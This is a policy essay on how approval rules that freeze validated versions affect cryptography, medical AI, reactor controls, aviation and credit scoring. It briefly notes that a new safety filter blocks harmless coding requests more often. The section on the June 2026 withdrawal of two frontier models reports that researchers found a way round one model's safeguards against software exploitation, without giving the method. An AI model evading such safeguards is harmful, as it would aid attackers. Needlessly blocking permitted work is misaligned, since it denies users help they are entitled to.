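Its likely successor has the same problem. OpenSSL has submitted version 3.5.4 for validation, but the last two flaws in the table were not fixed until versions 3.5.6 and 3.5.7. If the programme approves 3.5.4 unchanged, agencies that adopt it will eliminate three known flaws and keep two.

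The danger from these flaws seems limited, since OpenSSL suggests a workaround for each of the five that remain in version 3.1.2. For the slow key checks, a program can reject very large keys before checking them. The timing leak in signatures is harder to work around. OpenSSL advises against using the module for these signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre, and customers of a public cloud service can't easily rule that out.

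Staying on an old version also protected some users. CVE-2026-28386 affects only the newer 3.6 module, so version 3.1.2 never had it. Another flaw, CVE-2022-2274, entered the library in version 3.0.4, which nobody had validated. Updates sometimes introduce new faults, as with the prescription checker, but among the flaws on OpenSSL's list that affect the module, old faults waiting for a validated repair are much more common.

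### How many modules stay as they were

OpenSSL publishes more about its flaws than many vendors do. The best available broader count comes from *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a security practitioner's post on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Of 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3, 324 (78 percent) had no recorded public update after their initial validation.

The original data appear to be the FIPS 140-3 Corpus, which the same author describes in Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*. The corpus combines NIST's certificate records with the security documents vendors publish for their modules. The author discloses being an adviser to Binarly, a company whose research on firmware flaws the post cites as evidence.

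The count doesn't mean that 78 percent of modules have unrepaired flaws. A module certified last month is unlikely to have needed an update yet, and some modules may have no known flaws. NIST also issues a new certificate when a vendor makes a substantial update, so a count of changes to existing entries could miss such updates. The corpus would be more informative if it matched each certificate to the flaws disclosed since it was issued, as OpenSSL does for its own modules.

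Vendors have a plausible reason to leave validated code alone. Peter Hesse, replying to Unmitigated Risk, argued that the rules punish them for fixing it, because a change can mean paying for another validation and waiting a year or more. The faster route weakens this argument when the change fixes a published security flaw. It doesn't help much with other improvements, such as replacing error-prone old code before anyone finds a specific flaw in it.

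A certificate can also draw attention away from the code around the module. Many devices use a program called U-Boot to start up and check that their firmware is genuine. Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot reads firmware files and verifies their signatures. The cryptography was sound, but an attacker could exploit the ordinary code that prepared the data for it. Unmitigated Risk points out that a certificate may record that a device uses a version of U-Boot without showing whether the vendor has applied the relevant patches.

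### FedRAMP puts the repair first

The main correction came from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services for US agencies. Its *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) explains that cloud providers may need to patch a flaw faster than anyone can test and revalidate the patched software. According to government guidance that FedRAMP cited, attackers were using 42 percent of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. Most flaws may never be exploited, but providers can't wait a year to find out which ones will be.

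In its January 2025 policy, FedRAMP (2025) generally preferred an unvalidated module without known flaws to a validated module with known flaws. Under the policy, a provider on an "update stream" installs the latest fixes whether or not they have been validated, while one on a "validated module stream" installs only validated versions. FedRAMP encourages update streams and requires providers to install a newer version promptly if doing so is feasible and would remove a known flaw.

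A provider may still have good reason to keep the validated version if it has already contained the known flaws in other ways, as the OpenSSL workarounds might. It should also consider how much the new version differs from the validated one, and whether the supplier has a good record of getting modules validated.

FedRAMP also worried that keeping an old module can force a provider to keep old versions of other components that depend on it, which may have severe flaws. So OpenSSL's finding that most flaws lie outside the module is reassuring only if a provider can update the rest of the software separately.

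The policy still required providers on an update stream to keep evidence that updated major versions were submitted to NIST's programme within six months of release. Providers using a module with no validated predecessor needed a plan for moving to a validated one, and an independent assessor had to examine the unvalidated module thoroughly. FedRAMP also wanted suppliers to use NIST's automated tests of cryptographic algorithms, which suppliers can run for every release after the initial setup. These tests cover less than a full validation, but they give buyers some evidence about the new version.

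FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) made the new approach part of the programme's consolidated rules. Providers could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026, and the rules apply to existing certifications from 1 January 2027, with a grace period. They accept either a validated module or an update stream of a validated module. Depending on the class of certification, this is optional, recommended or required.

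These rules on module use set no six-month deadline for resubmission, but they require the update stream to come from a module whose validation is still active. For example, OpenSSL's certificates for versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 were due to expire on 21 September 2026. A provider whose update stream depended on one of them would then need another valid certificate for it.

In October 2026 FedRAMP clarified that an update stream doesn't cover algorithms that the validated module never contained. OpenSSL 3.5, for example, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. A provider under the strictest wording can't treat them as a routine update to version 3.1.2, so it has to find or wait for another validated module that includes them. The rule is a sensible safeguard against untested cryptography, but it can delay protection against a new threat.

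FedRAMP's change covers cloud services. NIST still describes unvalidated cryptography as equivalent to no protection for federal agencies in general.

### What validation still buys

Before the programme began in 1995, each government office judged encryption products for itself, without common requirements. Validation gave offices an independent test and saved vendors from satisfying each office separately. It also keeps out vendors that wrongly claim their homemade encryption is secure, the equivalent of System D. FedRAMP's preference for repairs depends on that earlier validation, because a small change to a validated module is much less risky than code that no outsider has examined.

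Unmitigated Risk also credits FIPS 140 with making organisations keep important keys apart from the rest of their software. The post shows why this matters with the Storm-0558 attack, in which intruders obtained a Microsoft signing key that had leaked from an isolated system, then used it to forge access tokens and break into customers' email accounts. A device that never releases its keys would have made the attack much harder.

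Even a current certificate gives no assurance that a product uses the validated module correctly, as NIST acknowledges. To judge whether data are safe, a buyer also needs evidence about how the vendor built the product and how quickly it fixes flaws.

### Medical AI and locked algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with AI that analyses scans or helps doctors make decisions. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm can change its behaviour as it learns from new data.

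Locked algorithms suited the FDA's process because the manufacturer could test a finished product and then sell that same product. Under the usual device rules, a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. An algorithm that learned from every patient might make such a change without anyone deciding to, and the version in the hospital would gradually diverge from the one in the application.

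A locked algorithm can still become less accurate when the conditions around it change. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different from those in the original tests, the software's error rate may rise. The manufacturer could retrain the software on images from the new scanner, but might then have to submit the new version for review before hospitals could use it.

The FDA treats security repairs more leniently than FIPS 140 traditionally did. Under its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, manufacturers usually don't need FDA review for changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity. Changes that alter a medical AI device's medical performance are therefore harder to handle.

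### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for specified future changes along with the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on plans for AI software asks for three things:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
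- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will control the risks

If a later change fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

Suppose the maker of a prescription checker plans to retrain it every three months as new drugs are released. Its plan could require each new version to catch at least 98 percent of the dangerous drug combinations in an independent test set, with no fall in performance for children or older patients. A version that caught 97 percent could not be released. Changing the software to prescribe drugs as well as check them would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

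An early example came in February 2020, when the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The manufacturer included a plan for future modifications, almost three years before the law explicitly provided for such plans.

A change control plan has an advantage over FedRAMP's approach because it requires testing before release. FedRAMP lets providers use a repaired module before it is validated, because leaving a known flaw in place during validation is dangerous. A change control plan keeps out a bad update if the agreed tests can detect what is wrong with it. But the manufacturer has to foresee the change. A plan for routine retraining doesn't help if researchers invent a much better kind of model, or if doctors discover an error that the planned changes don't address.

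The choice of tests matters more under such a plan, because many versions may be approved using the same tests. A manufacturer that tests every version on the same cases can gradually fit its software to those cases without improving it for other patients. Fresh test data reduce this risk, although collecting them makes frequent updates more expensive.

Generative systems, which produce open-ended output such as text, are harder to fit into this framework. A language model that generates text partly at random can give different answers to the same question even if nobody has altered it, so it doesn't meet the FDA's definition of locked. Developers can often remove the randomness, but they still have to decide what counts as a correct answer when a doctor can ask almost anything. A plan for a tumour detector can set a minimum detection rate, while one for a general medical assistant would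 need tests for a vast range of conversations.

Many generative products also depend on a general-purpose model from another company. If that company decides when to change the model and reveals little about the changes, the device maker can't describe them in advance. The device maker could insist on keeping an old version, but then the model would be frozen again. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative devices.

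### What the records show after approval

Any rule that lets algorithms change depends on somebody noticing when a change goes wrong. One widely quoted figure suggests that manufacturers seldom commit to this when they apply. Konrad and colleagues noted that only 9.0 percent of AI devices had documents with a prospective study of their use after approval, a figure from a 2024 scoping review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*.

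The review counted what appeared in the FDA's published decision documents. The figure shows that outsiders usually couldn't learn from those documents how anyone would check a device in use. Some of the other 91 percent may still have been monitored, because a manufacturer could have started a study later without any mention in the documents.

Evidence from before approval was often limited as well. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered all AI devices that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. For most devices, neither the public summary nor a journal article reported the study's design or timing. Among the few that reported both, most relied on retrospective observational studies, which analyse existing data and provide weaker evidence of what a device does for patients than randomised trials would.

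The same study found reports of adverse events for 5.2 percent of devices and recalls for 5.8 percent. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared through the same process. AI devices may be relatively safe, or people may not recognise or report the harm they cause. If an algorithm misses a tumour, the doctor may not discover the error for months and may never connect it to the software.

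The FDA's adverse event database is a poor tool for telling these explanations apart. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the database's reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. The study found that a great deal of information was missing and that much of the rest was inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also left out the most significant risks specific to AI, such as the risk that the data used to train and test a model did not resemble the patients it would serve.

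Konrad and colleagues propose that a deployment should require both monitoring and preset thresholds for restricting or withdrawing it. Good test results could not make up for lacking either. This would suit a device that changes under a plan, since a regulator could stop a version that passed its tests but did badly in hospitals.

### Two ways to let improvements through

| | Cryptographic modules | Medical AI |
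|---|---|---|
| What the rule froze | A named version of the module | The tested algorithm, except for changes too small to need a submission |
| What records document | Validated versions with known flaws, and long waits for full validation | Adverse events and recalls, with no established link to delayed updates |
| What remains an inference | Break-ins through flaws left unrepaired to keep a certificate | Harm to patients that a better version would have prevented |
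| How regulators loosened the rule | FedRAMP allows the repair first and validation later | The FDA approves specified changes and their tests in advance |
| Main risk of the remedy | A repair introduces a fault before anyone outside tests it | The agreed tests miss a fault in a new version |

The evidence of a conflict is much stronger for cryptography. Every flaw in OpenSSL's table has a public identifier and a list of repaired versions, so anyone can see which fixes a validated module is missing. But neither FedRAMP nor Unmitigated Risk identifies a break-in that happened because an organisation kept a flawed module for its certificate. The case for FedRAMP's policy is based on known flaws and on how quickly attackers exploit some of them.

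Medical AI has no comparable public list of improvements that manufacturers could have released but didn't. A company may have a more accurate version in its laboratory, or may never build one because another submission would cost too much. Either way, outsiders can't count the patients whom the better version would have helped. Freezing a version plausibly harms patients, particularly where scanners or patients change, but these records don't show how much.

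Both remedies keep much of the original assurance because they start from a system that has already passed. They make it easier for V's developer to improve V. They help C's developer much less, since C has no approved version to update and its developer still has to produce the first proof.

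## Rules that demand proof that faults are absent: reactors, aircraft and frontier models

Some regulators ask for evidence that a particular kind of fault is absent, not just that harm is rare. They usually do this because a single failure could be disastrous. Whether a developer can supply that evidence depends largely on how simple the device is.

Suppose an engineer wants to check a switching device with 20 inputs, each either on or off. There are 2²⁰ possible input patterns, or about a million, so a rig that tests a million patterns a second can check the device's response to every one in about a second. If the device also has 12 bits of memory, its response depends on earlier inputs too, so the engineer has to test every pattern in every memory state. That makes 2³² combinations and takes about 72 minutes. With 64 bits of inputs and memory in total, the rig would need about 585,000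 years.

Even a small computer has far more than 64 bits of memory. Engineers can review its code, test typical cases and prove some properties, but they usually can't show that no fault remains. A rule that requires such proof favours old, simple equipment, even if that equipment breaks down more often. The old equipment is also installed already, and its owner rarely needs new approval to keep it.

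### One fault in every channel

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if one passes a limit. Plants have several copies of this system, called channels, so that one broken channel doesn't leave the reactor unprotected.

Suppose each of two channels fails to act once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the channels fail together once in a million demands. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both channels, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and call their share of all failures, here 0.1, the beta factor.

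Identical software is a shared cause of failure because every copy contains the same mistakes. Analogue equipment has shared causes too, such as corrosion or bad maintenance. But worn parts seldom fail at the same moment, whereas two computers running the same faulty code may both fail as soon as they receive the same unusual input.

The beta factor for digital equipment is therefore very important, but nobody knows it well. Idaho National Laboratory prepared *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published it in June 2026. The report reviews an earlier analysis of a digital system that starts emergency cooling. In that analysis, the probability that the system would be unavailable was 1.7 in a million with a beta factor of 0.01 and 42 in a million, about 25 times higher, with a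 factor of 0.2. The analysts had to assume these factors because they had no suitable data from nuclear plants.

The commission set its policy on the problem in 1993. Applicants had to assume that a shared fault had disabled the digital protection system and show that the plant could still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of protection that was unlikely to have the same fault. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls.

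This policy was less strict than a demand for perfect software. Applicants could base their analysis on realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones, and a good enough backup didn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment. The commission's reviewers would also disregard the possibility of a shared software fault in a device simple enough to test completely. Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, began installing a fully digital protection system in 2011, so approval was possible. But an operator that wanted to replace an old analogue system often also had to pay for a second, different system or a long analysis showing that it didn't need one.

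Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, a report for the US Department of Energy, called the qualification of digital controls a "major impediment" to dealing with unreliable and obsolete analogue equipment. Some operators had put off upgrades specifically because of concern about common-cause failure. They kept the old systems running through expensive engineering and maintenance, while suppliers left the market and spare parts ran short.

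Thomas and Scarola wrote for a programme that helps existing reactors run longer, so they had reason to emphasise the obstacles. Their report is still good evidence of the behaviour expected under this kind of rule, because it identifies both the choice operators made and the requirement that led them to it. It is weaker evidence about safety, since well-maintained old equipment can be safe even if it is expensive.

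They also found that the ways digital controls save money create a risk. Combining several functions in one controller, connecting systems and standardising parts each give separate systems something in common that could fail. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping systems apart and buying them from different suppliers, but it then loses much of the saving.

The commission has since given applicants more ways to make their case. In SECY-22-0076, a 2022 policy paper, its staff proposed letting applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection against common-cause failure a system needs, and letting them rely on measures other than a second, different system. The commissioners approved the change, with modifications, in 2023. An applicant can now argue that a shared fault would add very little to the plant's overall risk, but this requires a credible estimate of how likely the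 fault is, which the available data don't provide.

### What reactor operating records show

In a study for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory looked for digital failures in the reports that US plants must file after significant events. Plants filed 1,580 such reports from 2016 to 2023. A keyword search found 206 candidates, and manual checks confirmed that 43 involved digital controls. Hardware failed in 23 of these cases and software in 20.

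Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns in those years, or 5.6 percent. Most digital failures affected systems that help run the plant. The largest groups affected turbine controls (21 percent) and the controls that feed water to the reactor or steam generators (19 percent). About 12 percent affected the systems that shut the reactor down or start emergency equipment.

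The digital share of all reports rose from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023, but this doesn't show that digital equipment became less reliable. The total number of reports fell from 364 to 144, while plants were replacing analogue equipment with digital. To calculate failure rates and say which kind is safer, researchers would need to know how many digital and analogue systems were in use and for how long.

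The study's account of common-cause failures draws on earlier work. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by power companies, examined events from 1987 to 2006 and reported no actual common-cause failure that disabled an entire digital safety system. This is an industry claim, although EPRI based it partly on reports plants filed with the regulator. Brookhaven National Laboratory later examined 97 digital events from 2005 to 2016 and classed 18 as potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

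The two results are compatible because Brookhaven included potential failures and equipment outside the safety systems, while EPRI's reassuring result concerned actual failures of whole safety systems. EPRI's data also included many near misses. In 27 of the 49 events that affected safety systems, more than one redundant channel had the same defect. Usually nothing triggered the defect in all the channels at once, so they didn't fail together.

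One of EPRI's cases shows why regulators don't find this very comforting. A design flaw in an automatic self-test could, under certain conditions, have blocked the signal to inject emergency cooling water. EPRI judged that operators could have started the injection by hand, which supports the 1993 policy of requiring independent manual controls for such situations.

A good operating record can't settle the matter either, because reactors rarely need emergency protection. Suppose all 340 unexpected shutdowns had tested the same digital design, and it had worked every time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it could still fail as often as once in about 110 demands. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. At the rate of those eight years, all U.S. reactors together would need about 700 years to produce that many. Simulation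 can produce demands much faster, but the less realistic it is, the less the results show about the design.

The regulator therefore has a good case for asking for more than a clean record. Its case is weaker when the digital upgrade is compared with the system it would replace. An operator that delays the upgrade keeps a system whose failures are familiar but whose parts are ageing. The delay also leaves the next applicant with no more data on how digital protection performs. NRC's study reports anecdotal evidence, again from EPRI, that digital feedwater controls have made plants much more reliable. Event databases largely miss such improvements because they record failures.

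Even keeping the old design does not always keep software out. A European review of operating experience describes a plant that installed relays to control its emergency diesel generators and discovered years later that they contained software. The relays had looked like simple replacement parts, and nobody had analysed their software as a possible common cause of failure.

Thomas and Scarola recommended research into two remedies. The first was to extend complete testing, which covers every combination of inputs and internal states, to more kinds of digital device. This would work best for small devices with little memory. The second was to make sure that no single trigger could set off a hidden defect in several systems at the same time. The second fits EPRI's findings better because it is meant to prevent simultaneous failures even though systems will share defects.

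### Optional safety equipment in light aircraft

Nuclear regulators deal with equipment whose failure could be catastrophic, but in light aviation the cost of approval also kept out equipment that could do little harm if it failed.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Most light aircraft display airspeed but not this angle, although stall speed varies. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in straight and level flight will stall at about 71 knots in a level turn with a 60-degree bank. An angle-of-attack indicator shows how close the wing is to stalling at any speed, and it can warn a pilot who is turning too tightly just before landing.

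Military and large civil aircraft had used these devices for many years. In February 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged that the effort and cost of getting approval had limited their use in light aircraft. Owners of home-built aircraft could already fit them, because those aircraft don't need approved parts.

The FAA introduced a simpler procedure for indicators that supplement the required instruments. The manufacturer sends the FAA a letter certifying that the indicator meets a published industry standard and is made under a suitable quality system. In 2016 the FAA extended the idea to other optional safety equipment whose failure would have only minor effects. An optional warning device could then qualify with much less evidence than an instrument the pilot depends on.

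The limit to minor failures is essential. On Boeing's 737 MAX, readings from an angle-of-attack sensor could trigger software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. False readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An angle-of-attack indicator on a light aircraft can mislead a pilot, but it doesn't move the controls, and the pilot still has the original instruments. A regulator may therefore need different evidence for two devices with similar sensors, depending on what each can do when it fails.

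Accident statistics don't show how many lives the change has saved. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the fatal accident rate in general aviation, which covers most private flying, fell below 1 per 100,000 flight hours in 2016 for the first time in 50 years. It was slightly above 1 again in 2018 and 2019. These rates cover aircraft with and without the indicators, and pilot training and other equipment changed over the same period.

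A real benefit could easily go unnoticed in such figures. Suppose there are 200 fatal accidents a year, 50 of them caused by stalls. If a tenth of the aircraft get an indicator and it halves their risk of a fatal stall, it prevents 2.5 accidents a year. Chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 14 in either direction. To detect the benefit, researchers would need to know which aircraft had indicators and how much each aircraft flew.

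The FAA's admission is strong evidence that the old rules discouraged a useful device. It is plausible that the rules led to deaths, but that claim is based on how stalls happen and what the device shows the pilot, not on a measured fall in accidents.

### Why learned software fits aircraft certification badly

The usual standard for aircraft software, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe, is built around traceability. Developers begin with what the system must do, break it down into detailed requirements, and write code to meet each one. They must then show that every requirement is implemented and tested, and that no code is there without a reason.

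For example, a requirement might be to warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the height with 500 and the line that checks the wheels. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each of these conditions can change the result by itself. The standard grades software by the consequences of failure, with 71 objectives for the most critical grade and 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

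Suppose a developer instead trains a neural network to find runways in camera images. The code may be only a few hundred lines that multiply and add numbers. The network's ability to recognise a runway is stored in millions of learned numbers, and no reviewer can trace any one of them to a requirement. A single test image might run almost every line of code, so the usual measures of test coverage could be excellent even if the network handles fog badly.

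The developer also can't write the detailed requirements in the usual way. If engineers could specify every pattern of pixels that counts as a runway, they wouldn't need to train a network. The training images serve as part of the specification, so a gap in the images is like a missing requirement. If the images include no snow-covered runways, the network can fail in winter even if the code is flawless.

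In the most critical uses, testing alone can't make up for learned software's lack of traceable development. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure in a large airliner to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that directly would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers don't demonstrate this for conventional software either, but traceable development gives them much of the confidence that testing can't. Developers of learned software need a substitute, and formal verification can't yet provide one for large networks.

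The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance, which shifts much of the required proof from the code to the data. A developer must define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the data represent those conditions, control the training process, and test how well the model handles new cases. It must then show that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one it trained.

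EASA's guidance, updated in 2024, covers AI systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 the agency formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026. The proposal moved towards binding criteria, but developers couldn't yet rely on it as a settled route to approval.

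The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, as the FDA does. It favours gradual adoption that begins with less critical functions, so that experience there can inform decisions about more dangerous ones. The roadmap gives a direction for policy but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for a particular network. American and European standards groups have also been working together on a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain AI.

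Starting with less critical uses is sensible, but it produces little evidence about the most critical ones. A runway detector that only advises pilots can build a record of correct and incorrect detections, but that record can't show how safe the aircraft would be without a pilot checking. A simple, fully verified backup controller could limit the damage from some of the network's mistakes, if engineers can define when the backup must take over.

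It is uncertain how much this delay reduces safety. A clear case of the bias would be a learned system that outperformed the approved alternative in realistic conditions but failed to get approval only because nobody could trace its behaviour. The mismatch with the standard is real, but it doesn't prove that such a system exists.

### Why the US government withdrew two frontier models

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable AI models. The official record mostly suggests that it acted for some reason other than a lack of proof that faults were absent, though the withdrawal at first looks like another demand for such proof.

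Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

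On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality on such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and warned that holding every developer to the government's standard would stop essentially all new frontier models. If the government did require proof that no bypass existed, its demand would be an extreme example of the rules in this section, and only models too weak to be dangerous could pass.

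Lutnick's order didn't state a requirement to prove that faults are absent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order's two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both concern what the models can do and who might use them.

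News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, noted that Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he didn't identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible, and questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The legal grounds are therefore evidence of what the government was prepared to assert, but may not be its full motive.

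Officials gave several other explanations. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that one official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That concern is about capability, since better proof from Anthropic would not make government computers more secure. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a Politico report in which another official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking for cooperation.

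The government gave its most formal explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress. He attributed the order to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026) and indicated that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments. The government hasn't published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to the bypass.

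The government's choice of models also suggests that capability was essential. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. It also maintained that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow ways. Yet the government left the weaker models on the market. A rule requiring proof of perfect safeguards would have covered those models too, while a policy aimed at exceptional offensive ability would cover only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

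The order in which the models returned also suggests that proof of working safeguards was not the government's main concern. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 after an evaluation of "diversion risks". Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore came back first, for users whom the government trusted. Fable 5 would have been the more natural one to release first if the government had mainly wanted that proof.

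Evidence about safeguards still affected the outcome. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI tested it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement of 30 June, which withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. The government seems to have weighed a dangerous capability, a demonstrated weakness in the safeguards, and its trust in the company and its users. It acted on evidence of a bypass, and no official is on record demanding proof that there were no others. The withdrawal therefore isn't an example of a rule that favours verifiable systems over better ones.

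The order did have similar drawbacks. For two and a half weeks, most customers had to use less capable models, and Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. The order's net effect on safety depends on how many serious flaws defenders would have found and repaired with the more capable models during that time, and on how many attacks the order prevented. Neither number is public.

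The new filter has a smaller but lasting drawback. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Some programmers therefore now get answers from an older model because the company needed a block it could demonstrate to the government.

The government could still turn this approach into a demand for proof. Kessler told Congress that companies know the department has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June 2026 executive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration hadn't released its framework for that process, and that it was unclear even which models it covered. Without a published standard, a developer can't know in advance what evidence would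 be enough.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to draft a standard that would score each bypass of a safeguard rather than require safeguards to be perfect. The score would depend on how much ability the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. The developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator would want its own testers to assign the scores.

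## Rules that demand a model people can understand

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning to score applicants. Bank supervisors separately expect banks to understand the models they rely on. Both demands could push a bank towards a simpler, less accurate model. The bank would then turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. However, people can also find faults in a model they can read.

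### Why lenders must give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to know why a lender refused them. If the reason was high card balances, an applicant can pay them down, or dispute the record if it is wrong. Requiring lenders to give reasons also discourages discrimination, because it makes discriminatory reasons harder to hide.

Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. It doesn't require a specific number of reasons, according to the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the rule that lenders can't simply say an applicant's score was too low. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice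 can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

Reasons like these are easy to get from a traditional scorecard, which adds and subtracts points. If an applicant lost 40 points for high balances and 25 for a missed payment, the balances mattered more. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on the other. Suppose either problem alone lowers the score by 10 points, but both together lower it by 60. If the balances are counted first, they account for 10 points and the missed payment for 50. If the missed payment is counted first, those numbers are swapped. A popular method, based on what economists call Shapley values, averages over the possible orders and gives each factor 30. That convention is sensible, but other sensible ones can produce a different list of principal reasons for the same refusal.

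### Why supervisors want to understand the model

Bank supervisors worry about losses that haven't happened yet. Loans can take years to go bad, so a model introduced during a boom may have an excellent record despite a serious fault. If house prices rose throughout the years in its data, it may have learned that people who borrow against their homes nearly always repay. Testing it on more data from the same years would confirm the pattern. Someone who could see that the model relied on this pattern would ask what happens when prices fall.

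Understanding a model partly makes up for evidence about outcomes that will arrive too late. This helps most when the future may differ from the data and the person reading the model knows enough to notice.

### The US position in late 2026

The duty to give reasons was still in force in late 2026, although the federal government had withdrawn its main guidance on how the duty applies to algorithms. The CFPB had told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a complicated algorithm was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that reasons picked from its sample form had to accurately describe the factors the lender had used. For example, a lender that considered only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the form's broader "insufficient credit references".

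The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents withdrawn together. But the National Consumer Law Center notes that the bureau didn't question the content of any of them. The example about bank references doesn't depend on the circular, because it comes from Regulation B itself (text reposted by Compliance Alliance). The research group FinRegLab (April 2026) still described specific, accurate reasons as a legal requirement for lenders that use machine learning. The withdrawals therefore gave no new defence to lenders that can't explain their refusals, though these lenders may have less reason to expect federal enforcement.

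Regulation B has changed in other ways. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit in October over the bureau's removal or narrowing of three protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered lenders that discourage people from applying, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and claims about the unequal effects of a lending practice, but it did not change the duty to give reasons.

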